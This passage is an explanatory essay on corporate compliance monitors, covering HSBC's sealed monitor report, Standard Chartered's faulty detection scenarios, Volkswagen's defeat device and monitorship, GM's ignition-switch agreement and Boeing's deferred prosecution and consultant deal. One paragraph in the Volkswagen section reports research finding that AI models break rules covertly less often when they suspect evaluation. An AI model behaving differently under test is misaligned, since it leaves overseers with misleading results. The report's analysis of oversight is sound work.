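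HSBC replied that the events were in the past, that it had met its obligations, and that it was "a much safer institution than it was in 2012". It had increased its financial crime staff from a few hundred to about 5,000 by 2017, had spent more than $1 billion on compliance since 2015, and was screening nearly 690 million transactions a month. Like Northgate's 3,000 training certificates, these figures show a large effort but are weaker evidence of results.

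### Why prosecutors dropped the charges

On 11 December 2017 the Justice Department announced that HSBC had met its obligations, and then asked the court to dismiss the charges. Two people told BuzzFeed News that Cherkasky's team had recently sent the department a long letter, which one of them called a "five-year compilation of errors". They had hoped it would lead to a prosecution or a longer monitorship. In February 2018 HSBC told shareholders that the monitor had noted "significant progress" but believed that in certain areas the bank was "not yet adequately managing financial crime risk".

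The department justified the dismissal by saying that HSBC had complied with the DPA. This doesn't strictly contradict the monitor's findings, because a bank can carry out the reforms it promised and still miss a lot of dirty money. BuzzFeed News draws the harsher conclusion that the threat of prosecution was hollow and HSBC's staff knew it. Christina Rea, a former manager in the New York office, said the message from above was to "make it look like we're doing more". Prosecutors may instead have judged that a bank with thousands of new compliance staff had done enough. Cherkasky's final report and letter might settle the question, but neither is public.

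### The fight over the 2015 report

The dispute over secrecy began in November 2015, when Hubert Dean Moore Jr., a homeowner who had sued HSBC over its handling of his request for mortgage relief, wrote to Gleeson asking to see the January 2015 report. The Justice Department and HSBC objected, but Gleeson ruled for Moore in January 2016.

Gleeson reasoned that the government had chosen to file a criminal case in his court and leave it open for five years. It would then need his permission to drop the charges, and he could not properly decide whether to give it without knowing what the monitor had found. He wrote that if the report showed HSBC systematically laundering money for drug traffickers and prosecutors did nothing, it would demean the court for him "to sit by quietly". He therefore considered the report a judicial record, which the public has a right to see. He distinguished the AIG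 consultant's reports because nothing suggested that the judge in that case had cared about their contents.

An appeals court reversed Gleeson in July 2017. It held that the report was not relevant to any judicial function and that Gleeson had intruded on the executive branch's power to enforce the law by supervising the agreement, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017). On this view, a judge has little to do with a DPA while it runs, even though the charges are on the court's docket. Fortune (2017) reported that twenty-five media organizations had asked for the report's release, arguing that such documents help the public hold the government to account and understand how the courts work.

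The appeals court had noted that people could still request the report under the Freedom of Information Act. BuzzFeed reporter Jason Leopold did so in 2019, and he and BuzzFeed then sued. The department relied on an exemption for reports made for agencies that supervise financial institutions. Rogers (2024), writing for the appeals court in Washington, sent the case back to the trial judge, Rudolph Contreras, because the department also had to show that releasing each part would cause foreseeable harm. Contreras read the version Gleeson had proposed to release, and in January 2026 he allowed the department to withhold all of it.

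Gleeson and Contreras considered much the same objections and disagreed most about candor. The government argued that employees would tell a monitor less if their words might become public. Gleeson thought that removing names would solve this, especially since so many people were interviewed. Contreras doubted that banks as institutions would cooperate much less, since HSBC had agreed to cooperate "on pain of prosecution". But he accepted that individual employees would be more guarded, because a job title or a quoted email could identify them, and because loyal employees might hold back facts that would hurt the bank even if nobody could trace the disclosure to them. He concluded that the department could withhold most of the findings about HSBC's weaknesses on this ground.

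Neither judge gave as much weight to security. The government warned that criminals could use the report as a "road map". Gleeson found much of it too general to help a money launderer, and ordered the parties to black out the rest. Contreras thought a few more deletions would be enough. He pointed out that one passage on a software product's limits did not name the product, and he doubted that weaknesses from 2015 could undermine confidence in HSBC a decade later.

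Gleeson had sealed the five reviews of other countries and removed country names from the rest. Contreras ruled that this was not enough, because foreign regulators had expected the whole report to stay secret. An FCA official swore that publication would be a crime under British law, and that the FCA might refuse to share information with American authorities if outsiders could seek it through the courts. The department could therefore withhold even the routine passages on how the monitor did his work. This reasoning depends little on what the report contains, and it lets the authorities with the strictest secrecy rules decide what Americans can read about an American settlement.

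Cherkasky's position was less absolute. He wanted the report kept confidential but told Gleeson in 2015 that it was possible to produce a redacted version that would not harm his work, although it would lack important context.

Contreras wrote that he had seen no hint that the department was hiding embarrassing failures by regulators. That is some reassurance, but the report he read dates from January 2015 and can't explain a decision made in December 2017. Elise Bean, who led a Senate inquiry into HSBC and at first supported the settlement, told BuzzFeed News that "secret oversight and secret reports don't produce meaningful change".

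Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed again. In July 2026 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the appeals court to keep the report secret (*U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ*, 2026). They predicted that disclosure would lead banks and examiners to avoid difficult conversations and stop writing things down. The exemption covers only financial institutions, so a ruling in the groups' favor would not automatically protect a monitor's report on a carmaker or a software company.

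### Standard Chartered's faulty alerts

Standard Chartered settled with the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), the state's bank regulator, in September 2012. The bank had hidden the Iranian parties to about $250 billion in payments by deleting their details. It paid $340 million and accepted a two-year monitor chosen by the regulator. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Standard Charter to Pay $300 Million to Settle Charges* identifies the monitor as Ellen Zimiles of the consulting firm Navigant.

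Part of the monitor's job was to examine the software that Standard Chartered's New York branch used to look for money laundering. According to the *New York State Department of Financial Services’ Consent Order*, the software searched completed transactions for unusual patterns and alerted staff to investigate them. It did not block payments. The branch had set out the patterns, called detection scenarios, in a rulebook.

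The monitor's team gathered historical data and tried to test the scenarios using the rulebook's procedures. NYDFS (2014) reported that the rulebook did not match most of the scenarios in use, and that those scenarios contained errors or were incomplete. The system had therefore failed to flag a significant number of potentially high-risk transactions, many of them from Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. The order gave no figure, but a person briefed on the matter put the number "in the millions", according to a press summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute. Staff should have reviewed the missed transactions, though many may have been innocent.

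Suppose a rulebook calls for an alert when a new customer sends more than $50,000 abroad in a week, but a programmer has typed $500,000 into the monitoring system. A lawyer who reads the rulebook will find a sensible rule, and so will an auditor who asks the compliance staff to describe it, because the staff have read the same document. The mistake appears only when someone works out which of last year's payments should have produced an alert and compares them with the alerts the system produced.

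Standard Chartered could have done this itself. NYDFS found that the bank had not adequately tested the system before or after installing it, or properly audited it. Garrett and Mitchell's compliance trap is one reason a company might not test thoroughly. With a monitor, the test goes ahead whether or not the company wants to know the result.

In August 2014 Standard Chartered agreed to pay another $300 million and keep the monitor for two more years. It also had to stop clearing dollar payments through New York for high-risk retail business clients in Hong Kong, and its New York branch needed the regulator's approval to open dollar accounts for new customers. These restrictions would last until the detection scenarios were working "to a standard approved by the SCB Monitor". The bank accepted responsibility and said the vast majority of its clients were unaffected.

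The monitor's test did not cover all of the bank's problems. NYDFS's *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019) describes nearly 15,000 illegal payments for Iranian parties, worth more than $600 million, between November 2008 and July 2014. Most came before the monitor arrived, but several dozen passed through New York as late as 2014. Customers had sent instructions to the Dubai branch by fax or through online banking, and many of the faxes showed Iran's country code, +98, at the top of the page. A compliance officer in Dubai had warned about this in 2009, and a senior sanctions officer dropped a plan to check for the code after business staff complained about the work. The bank took less than a week to block faxes from Iran when it did so in May 2014.

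The 2019 order does not say whether the monitor examined those channels. Her mandate under the earlier settlement centered on the New York branch, where the software looked for patterns in completed payments, so it would not necessarily have shown that an instruction had reached Dubai from an Iranian fax machine. Standard Chartered paid NYDFS another $180 million. From January 2019, an independent consultant was helping the bank finish the fixes it had promised in 2012 and 2014.

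### Access, expertise and power

HSBC had agreed to give Cherkasky nearly unlimited access, but it could not waive Swiss secrecy law or issue a Sri Lankan visa. Zimiles had a narrower job, and the data she needed was in New York. This made her finding possible but kept her far from the fax machine in Dubai. A monitor's access therefore depends on what the company has agreed to, where the evidence is, and who else controls it.

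The test at Standard Chartered also required people who could work out what a detection system should have flagged and compare that with what it did flag, which a career in prosecution does not teach. Cherkasky's team evidently had enough expertise to see that HSBC's systems were poor, since it reported year after year that the bank's compliance technology was fragmented, but these reports did not get the problem fixed.

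Neither monitor could fine a bank or close an account, so the effect of their findings depended on the authority that received them. NYDFS licensed Standard Chartered's New York branch and could impose penalties of many sizes, so it could act on one bad test result within the original two-year term. It also tied part of the bank's dollar business to the monitor's approval, which gave her considerable indirect power. The Justice Department's main threat against HSBC was to revive the criminal charges, which could have done enormous damage to a bank of that size. Two people told BuzzFeed News that compliance officials in New York used to joke to regulators, "You wouldn't want something to happen to Buffalo, would you?" HSBC had thousands of employees in Buffalo.

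## Carmakers: Volkswagen and General Motors

An outside test exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions, as one had exposed Standard Chartered's faulty alerts. Researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road instead of relying on laboratory results. Volkswagen then spent three years under a monitor who had to judge the whole company, including its leaders' commitment to obeying the law. General Motors (GM) had failed to disclose a deadly fault in its ignition switches, and its monitor had a much smaller job.

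### How the defeat device worked

A carmaker can't sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its application must include the results of standard emissions tests and a description of any part or software that changes how the emission controls work. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) has its own approval process. During a test, the car's wheels turn on the rollers of a machine called a dynamometer while the car stays in place, and a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern is public, so manufacturers know it in advance.

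In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for American buyers, and much stricter U.S. limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of pollutants in exhaust, were about to take effect. Supervisors in engine development realized that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would want. Volkswagen admitted what they did instead in the *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* it signed with the U.S. Department of Justice in January 2017.

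Engineers borrowed an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, and wrote software that compared the car's movement with the standard test patterns. If the two matched, the software ran the emission controls properly and the car met the limit. If they didn't, it treated the car as being on the road and cut the controls back, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit. American law calls this a defeat device. The laboratory results that Volkswagen sent to regulators were accurate, because the controls worked properly during the tests.

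The software in Audi's larger engine did something similar with AdBlue, a mixture of urea and water that a diesel car injects into its exhaust to reduce NOx. It injected less AdBlue on the road, so the cars could have a smaller AdBlue tank, which left more room in the trunk, and go longer between services.

Some engineers objected in 2006 and took the matter to the head of their department, who told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 some cars began to break down. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two senior supervisors, and each told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it.

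The engineers then improved the device. Cars now started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software recognized a test. The software also began to check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which does not happen during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen added this feature to older cars during routine maintenance and told customers and regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars.

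### How outsiders found it

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens with the 2.0-liter engine, and they emitted up to about 40 times the NOx allowed in the American test. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014.

The study found the gap but did not explain it. CARB ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that did not address the cause. In March 2015 Audi staff assured CARB that their larger engine did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day.

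CARB and the EPA made more progress once they threatened to refuse certificates for Volkswagen's other 2016 diesels. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB that would keep the defeat device secret. The next day, an employee disobeyed them and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen admitted to the device on 3 September, and the EPA announced it on 18 September. About 585,000 cars in the United States had the device. Around the time of the admission, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered.

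One study with the right measurements was enough to show that something was wrong with Volkswagen's cars, but regulators got an explanation only 17 months later, after the company faced losing a year's sales and an insider ignored instructions.

AI developers have a partly similar problem, because some models behave differently when they recognize a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when they suspected they were being evaluated. By February 2026, models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, according to the International AI Safety Report. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device on purpose, whereas a model can learn such behavior in training without anyone intending it. An auditor at an AI developer could therefore look for the kinds of emails, meetings and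 supervisors that Volkswagen's investigators looked for, find that everyone had been honest, and still have misleading test results.

### The plea and the monitor's two jobs

In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. Its culpability score under the Sentencing Guidelines was 11. The score started at five points, gained five for the company's size and the involvement of senior people and three for obstruction, and lost two for cooperating and accepting responsibility. Volkswagen got no credit for its compliance program. This produced a fine range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. Prosecutors took about 20 percent off the bottom of the range for cooperation and subtracted the $11 billion that Volkswagen had already agreed to pay to car owners and an environmental fund, which left a fine of $2.8 billion. The Associated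 Press (2020) reported that Volkswagen's fines and settlements eventually came to more than $33 billion.

The plea agreement also required a monitor for three years. Prosecutors chose Larry Thompson from the candidates Volkswagen proposed. He had been Deputy Attorney General, the Justice Department's second-highest official, from 2001 to 2003, so his selection fits Brandon Garrett's complaint about former prosecutors.

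Thompson had two jobs, which Volkswagen's *Independent monitor* describes separately. As monitor under the criminal plea, he had to evaluate the company's whole compliance and ethics program, including whether the management board was committed to it. He reported his findings to Volkswagen and the Justice Department, and the plea agreement kept those reports from the public. As auditor under civil settlements with the EPA and California, he checked whether Volkswagen was carrying out a specific list of reforms and published a report every year.

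Volkswagen was on probation, but the agreement did not make the monitor a condition of probation. The sentencing judge therefore had little reason to supervise Thompson, and Volkswagen avoided a dispute like the one over HSBC's report. The monitorship also excluded Porsche, even though the diesel Porsche Cayenne used Audi's engine and had the same kind of defeat device.

### The monitor's team and Volkswagen's

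Thompson had one deputy for fraud, ethics and compliance and another for emissions and the environment. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Former U.S. Deputy Attorney General Larry D. Thompson and Team Complete Monitorship* identifies them as Scott Marrah, a former federal prosecutor, and Benjamin Wilson, an environmental lawyer who had monitored Duke Energy's cleanup of coal ash. Thompson's chief of staff came from StoneTurn, an advisory firm. Most of the leaders were lawyers, but the team also included auditors and emissions specialists.

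Besides paying for the monitor, Volkswagen had to commit a lot of staff time. According to McDevitt (2021), the company assembled 80 people from departments such as engineering, procurement, sales and internal audit to deal with Thompson's team. Over three years, they delivered more than a million pages, and the two sides held more than 8,000 meetings, or about ten every working day.

Thomas Meiers, who ran Volkswagen's side of the monitorship, put Thompson's team in offices next to his own, near the executive building, and organized a week of more than 40 briefings by managers. Meiers writes in *Volkswagen*, an article on managing the monitorship, that the company gave each part of Thompson's team a counterpart who knew the relevant business and could help it phrase requests. Without this help, Thompson, a former prosecutor from Atlanta, would have struggled to find the right engineer among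 670,000 employees.

Meiers also advises that members of the coordinating team accompany every interview, and that employees get a checklist or handbook to help them prepare. This probably makes answers more complete and better documented, but it could also make them less candid, since an engineer may not want to criticize his department in front of a colleague from headquarters. Volkswagen's approach was at least an improvement on HSBC's, where the monitor reportedly had trouble getting some people to attend interviews at all.

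### Documents Volkswagen withheld

Under the plea agreement, Volkswagen could try to withhold from Thompson anything that attorney-client privilege might cover, or that it reasonably believed the law, including German data protection law, barred it from handing over. This gave him less access than had been reported before his appointment, when Automobilwoche, a German trade newspaper, relayed a report that the monitor would be able to see every document and the company's entire IT system. Volkswagen first had to look for a solution that satisfied Thompson. If they could not agree, he could not overrule the company, but he could make it tell him and the prosecutors, in general terms, what it was withholding and why. The prosecutors could then consider asking for the material themselves.

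Thompson disclosed the dispute in his first public report, in August 2018. He had not received all the documents he wanted, according to DW's *VW auditor* (2018). Associated Press' *Monitor urges more openness at Volkswagen in wake of scandal* reports that he had raised the blacked-out passages with the company "on numerous occasions" and disagreed with some of its privilege claims. He wrote that he could not do his job properly unless the matter was settled before his next annual report. Volkswagen agreed to improve how it provided information.

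Volkswagen had some reason to be cautious. Customers and prosecutors in many countries were pursuing cases against it, and a company that shows a privileged document to an outsider, including its monitor, may lose the right to withhold that document from its opponents. In Germany, the company also had to involve data protection experts and works councils, which represent employees, before handing over material about its staff. These limits apply to any monitor of a large German company, even if the company's managers cooperate.

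Thompson later certified the compliance program, so he presumably thought he had received enough information. But the company under review initially decided which documents he could read, and a monitor can't easily judge how important a redacted passage is.

### What Thompson reported

Thompson's first public report, at 60 pages, identified two breaches of the settlement. Volkswagen had left required survey questions out of a new integrity campaign, and it had started certain vehicle tests without first telling California officials. Both breaches were minor, and the company had found and reported them itself.

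His confidential report earlier that year was apparently much harsher. Gardner Business Media's *U.S. Monitor Calls VW's Post-Scandal Reforms "Unsatisfactory"* cites the German newspaper *Bild am Sonntag*, which wrote that Thompson had criticized Volkswagen for failing to hold senior executives accountable or bring about a "true cultural change". If this secondhand account of an unpublished document is right, people who read only the public report learned about missing survey questions but not about the monitor's main concern. The two reports need not conflict, because the monitor was assessing whether Volkswagen had completed particular tasks under the civil settlements and whether its leaders were sincere about reform under the plea.

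In November 2018 Thompson praised Volkswagen's cooperation but said there was still "a lot of work to do". He said his team had read thousands of pages and spoken to hundreds of people, and would now begin testing whether the new procedures worked (Shalal, 2018, *Still a 'lot of work to do' for VW after diesel scandal*). By then he had been in the job for 17 months. Some delay was unavoidable, since Volkswagen had to write many of the procedures before anyone could test them, but the delay left about half the term for testing, the most useful part of the work. In October 2019 the Justice Department and Thompson gave Volkswagen another 90 days to finish testing and make corrections.

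### Changes to engineering and whistleblowing

Volkswagen began reorganizing before Thompson arrived. It put a member of the management board in charge of legal affairs and compliance, changed how it developed engines, and set up audits of those changes. It had also dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three others. The civil settlement required it to separate the staff who test cars for certification from those who develop them, so that engineers could no longer sign off on their own work. According to Volkswagen, the inspection company Bureau Veritas audited the carmaker's environmental management systems.

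Volkswagen says it introduced or revised nearly 300 internal rules during the monitorship, adopted one code of conduct for all 12 of its brands, and moved more decisions out of headquarters. A member of the group board took responsibility for each of Thompson's recommendations, and Meiers says he never saw anyone try to cut the budget for one. Volkswagen also created a board committee and a change program that aimed to give integrity the same priority as revenue and profit, according to its *Holistic integrity and compliance management system*.

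The changes to whistleblowing dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. Volkswagen set up phone and email channels for reporting misconduct and gave the system more staff and better technology. Its engineers had spoken up several times between 2006 and 2013, but to their own supervisors, who were responsible for the cheating. A channel outside engineering would have given them someone else to tell, but it would have worked only if the people receiving the reports were willing to block a car that the company badly wanted to sell.

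### What the certification meant

In September 2020 Thompson certified that Volkswagen had met its commitments under the plea agreement. The company said its new program "will prevent and detect" violations of anti-fraud and environmental laws, in a statement that Automotive World published as *Volkswagen AG successfully completes Independent Compliance Monitorship under Agreements with U.S. Authorities*. Under the plea agreement, Thompson had to judge whether the program was "reasonably designed and implemented" to prevent and detect violations, which is a lower standard. His team's announcement used the agreement's wording.

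The difference matters because a reasonable program can still miss cheating by a determined group of engineers. Thompson's certification was an informed opinion, based on three years of access and some testing, that Volkswagen had built a sensible system and was using it. He had to report any new defeat device he came across, but he did not have to certify that Volkswagen's cars were clean. The agreement directed him to documents, site visits, interviews and tests of the compliance program. He also could not vouch for what the company would do after he left, and he said that success would require "continued vigilance".

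Thompson's last public audit, in June 2020, found no new violations of the civil settlements. That is good evidence that Volkswagen had completed the reforms on the list. The basis for the broader certification is harder to judge from outside, because the plea agreement kept the monitor's reports confidential, including any results of his tests. The EPA also relied on a second auditor, which Volkswagen accepted in 2019 for a planned three years to keep its eligibility for American government contracts.

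### General Motors

GM's misconduct concerned an ignition switch that moved too easily. In some small cars, the switch could slip out of position if the car hit a bump, especially when the driver had a heavy key ring. The engine then shut off, disabling the safety systems. Michigan Public's *GM to pay $900 million to settle criminal case over ignition switch* (2015) reported that GM admitted waiting ten years to recall the cars. It eventually recalled 2.59 million. Bloomberg's *GM to pay $900 million after probe* (2015) linked the switch to at least 124 deaths, while prosecutors noted that GM had acknowledged 15.

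In September 2015 GM signed a three-year DPA and forfeited $900 million. It admitted that it had failed to tell the federal road safety regulator about the defect and had misled consumers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). Prosecutors charged no individuals.

GM described the monitor's task as reviewing policies in "certain discrete areas", in a statement quoted by CarNewsCafe. The department approved Bart Schwartz for the job in October 2015, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors* (2015) sets out what he had to examine:

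- how well GM corrected its earlier statements and assurances about vehicle safety
- how well it passed allegations and engineering analyses from lawsuits to the people who decide on recalls
- whether it followed its own recall process
- whether it dealt properly with known defects in the certified used cars it sold

Automotive Fleet reported that the monitor would also run a phone line for employees and others to report safety violations anonymously. Those calls would go to someone outside the company, an advantage over an internal hotline like Volkswagen's.

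In September 2018, after the three years had passed, a federal judge dismissed the charges at the prosecutors' request. The dismissal means prosecutors thought GM had kept the agreement. It doesn't show how much faster safety complaints were reaching the people who could order a recall, which would be the best measure of whether the monitor had helped.

### A whole culture or one process

In principle, a monitor can follow individual cases to answer the questions GM's monitor had to ask. Suppose GM faces 40 lawsuits in one year over cars that lost power while moving. The monitor can find out when GM's engineers analyzed each crash and when that analysis reached the recall committee. If 12 of the analyses never arrived and the rest took an average of five months, the process is broken, and a count the following year will show whether GM has fixed it. An engineer could do much of this work,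 and GM would find it hard to dispute the result.

A monitor cannot establish by a similar count whether Volkswagen's board is committed to honesty. The monitor can look at promotions, bonuses, discipline and the treatment of people who object, but must then weigh these against each other, and two careful monitors could reach different conclusions. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (2026) calls Volkswagen a leading example of a monitorship that directly addressed corporate culture, on the reasoning that misconduct with cultural causes needs more than new procedures.

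That reasoning fits Volkswagen better than it would have fitted GM. Prosecutors expected GM to improve if information about defects reached the people who decided on recalls. At Volkswagen, supervisors already had the information and chose to cheat. A monitor who reviewed only the certification process in 2010 could have found every form filed on time and every laboratory result correct. To find the cause of the cheating, the monitor would have needed to ask why supervisors kept overruling the engineers who objected.

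A narrow mandate also leaves out misconduct that the settlement did not foresee. Schwartz, for instance, was not assigned to look for emissions cheating at GM. But prosecutors can combine a broad mandate with a narrow technical check, as in Volkswagen's settlements. In addition to Thompson's review of the company, the civil settlement required Volkswagen to test cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating. If a car had passed in the laboratory and failed on the road, that would have been evidence of a problem, regardless of what the board believed about its own integrity.

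## Boeing: an agreement without a monitor

Unlike HSBC, Volkswagen and GM, Boeing had no monitor under its January 2021 settlement of a fraud case. The terms let it test its own compliance program and report the results to prosecutors. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that the program had never met the agreed standard.

### How Boeing deceived the regulator

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011. Its engines were larger than the previous 737's and made the nose pitch up in one kind of sharp, high-speed turn. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down. At first, MCAS could switch on only in that turn, which passenger flights don't normally make.

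Two separate groups at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the plane. One decided whether it was airworthy, and the other how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Boeing wanted "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours, rather than "Level D" training, which required sessions in a full-flight simulator. Boeing later estimated that avoiding the simulator sessions had saved it $243.6 million.

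Boeing then changed MCAS so it could switch on at nearly any speed, including around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the airworthiness group but not the training group, which provisionally approved Level B in August 2016 based on the old description. That November, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The two pilots then hid what they knew and got the training group to delete MCAS from its report. Airlines' manuals and training materials also left it out.

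The crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. MCAS had activated on both flights. Boeing admitted the deception in 2021 and again in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

### The agreement of January 2021

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and deferred the case for three years. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing owed $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families, plus a penalty of $243.6 million, the bottom of the Sentencing Guidelines range.

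Prosecutors gave four reasons for not requiring a monitor. The misconduct was neither widespread nor facilitated by senior management. Other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness group about the change to MCAS. Boeing had already improved its compliance program, and it had agreed to report to the department. The agreement also recorded facts that supported requiring a monitor. Boeing had frustrated the investigation for its first six months, and it had a 1989 criminal conviction, a 2006 non-prosecution agreement and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality.

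Boeing had to meet prosecutors at least every three months and send them three written reports over the term. Boeing planned each review, carried out the interviews and tests, and wrote up the results. Prosecutors commented on the plans and made the final decision on them, but no outsider had to check the work. The reports were confidential. Boeing also had to tell prosecutors promptly about any evidence that its staff had defrauded a regulator or an airline.

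Some of the victims' families asked the court to add a monitor. In February 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that he had no authority to change the agreement, Compliance Week reported, and an appeals court agreed that December. Prosecutors had told the court that the Justice Department was "best positioned" to evaluate Boeing's compliance, and Boeing had called a further monitor "duplicative", according to court papers that JD Supra quoted.

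### The door plug and the breach

In January 2024, days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. More than a dozen lawsuits over passengers' injuries were still pending in August 2026, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*.

On 14 May 2024 prosecutors notified the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. They did not accuse it of a second fraud. Arnold & Porter's *The Boeing DPA Breach* (2024) argues that declaring a breach on this ground put prosecutors "squarely in the business of corporate compliance".

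Factory problems can be treated as a failure to prevent fraud because a false stamp in a plane's build records can lead to a false statement to the regulator. Before Boeing delivers a 737 MAX to an American customer, an employee certifies to the FAA that the plane matches its approved design and is safe to fly. That employee relies on the build records, in which mechanics and inspectors stamp each step as complete.

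Prosecutors found that Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports about improper stamping. Its compliance staff responded with training and reminders, but the company did too little testing to learn whether these measures worked. In April 2024 Boeing told prosecutors about false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina. The employees involved did not understand the stamping policy.

Removal records had a similar weakness. A worker who takes out an installed part is supposed to create a record so that the part is reinstalled and inspected. Boeing received numerous reports that workers were breaking this rule, and since 2019 the FAA had repeatedly taken action over violations.

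Boeing had also warned in its own risk assessments that work done out of sequence, usually to fix something missed earlier, could result in an unairworthy plane. Senior executives prioritized moving planes through the factory. The compliance department took no part in the risk assessments, so it never considered whether out-of-sequence work might produce false records.

Boeing did not admit to the department's conclusions and hinted in court that it had legitimate arguments against the finding. The families' lawyers believed that the door-plug accident had forced the department to act, though the department's written explanation doesn't mention it. If they are right, the accident prompted prosecutors to act when three years of meetings and reports had not. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether Boeing left out the factory problems or prosecutors read about them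 and did nothing.

### The plea deal and why the judge rejected it

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve three years of probation and accept a monitor. Companies usually draw up the list of candidates for monitor, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) gave that task to prosecutors. They would advertise the job publicly and pick six candidates, Boeing could strike one, and prosecutors would choose from the rest.

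The families wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive the monitor's reports, because they thought the department had failed for three years to make Boeing comply. O'Connor agreed with much of this, and in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024), issued on 5 December, he rejected the deal for two reasons, both about the monitor.

The first was a clause promising that prosecutors would choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion". The department said it would choose on merit, and that diversity included professional experience outside the department. O'Connor did not believe that this ruled out considering race, and he thought the public had to be confident that the monitor would be chosen for competence alone.

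O'Connor's second reason was that the deal sidelined the court. Boeing's probation would have required it to hire a monitor but not to follow the monitor's recommendations, so he could not have treated a refusal as a violation. He wrote that "the Government's attempt to ensure compliance has failed" and that the court now had to step in. Parties can respond to such a ruling by writing a stronger agreement or by reaching one that doesn't need the judge's approval.

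### A consultant instead of a monitor

On 29 May 2025, under a new administration, the department and Boeing signed an NPA. It raised the total penalty to $487.2 million, the top of the range, with credit for the half that Boeing had already paid. Boeing agreed to pay another $444.5 million to the families and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, counting from July 2024. The company no longer had to plead guilty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a free-market legal group, wrote that unless prosecutors drop a case altogether, an NPA is "as good as it gets" for a company, especially one they have already charged. Boeing had to hire an "independent compliance consultant" instead of accepting a monitor.

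| | Boeing's self-reporting, 2021 | Monitor in the rejected 2024 plea deal | Consultant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | No outsider | Prosecutors, from their own list of six, less one that Boeing may strike | Boeing proposes one person; prosecutors approve or refuse |
| Who tests the program | Boeing | The monitor, who may also use Boeing's tests | Boeing, with the consultant observing |
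| Access | Prosecutors can ask Boeing for information | Records, sites and staff on reasonable request, subject to privilege and other law | No general right of access, but can report unjustified withholding |
| Recommendations | None | Boeing adopts them within a deadline or proposes an alternative | Boeing decides, and gives prosecutors its reasons for refusing |
| Reports | From Boeing to prosecutors; confidential | To prosecutors and Boeing's board, with public summaries | To prosecutors; confidential |
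| Outsider's final certification | None | Yes | None; executives certify the program |

Besides advising Boeing, the consultant must report apparent crimes directly to prosecutors, can ask to meet them at any time, and cannot work for Boeing for two years afterwards. But prosecutors may judge Boeing's candidate only on qualifications and independence, so they cannot reject a suitable candidate because they know of a tougher one. The consultant mostly observes Boeing's own tests, whereas a monitor could have designed tests that Boeing did not expect.

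The two agreements also differ on public safety. Under the plea deal, a monitor who found possible misconduct that endangered the public was to report it directly to prosecutors and not to Boeing. The 2025 agreement gives the consultant the same instruction for misconduct by senior management and for obstruction of justice, but not for danger to the public.

Boeing told investors that the agreement runs for two years from the date the company retains the consultant, so it can't expire before mid-2027 unless prosecutors end it early.

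### The dismissal and the appeals

The department still needed O'Connor's permission to drop the charge. The families who objected argued that the deal freed Boeing from independent monitoring and let it buy its way out of a conviction. They also said that prosecutors had waited too long to revive the charge if Boeing broke its promises again. They accused the department of trying to get around the judge, since the NPA barred it from prosecuting Boeing for the MCAS fraud even if he refused to dismiss the case. The department said that the families of 110 victims either supported settling before trial or did not oppose the NPA, Fortune (2025) reported.

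O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 but made clear that he disliked the deal. He pointed out in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the department had insisted the year before that Boeing could not reform without a monitor, yet now trusted the company to choose its own consultant. He called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession. The department had noted that a jury acquitted one of the technical pilots, but O'Connor answered that the pilot had argued he was a scapegoat for the company.

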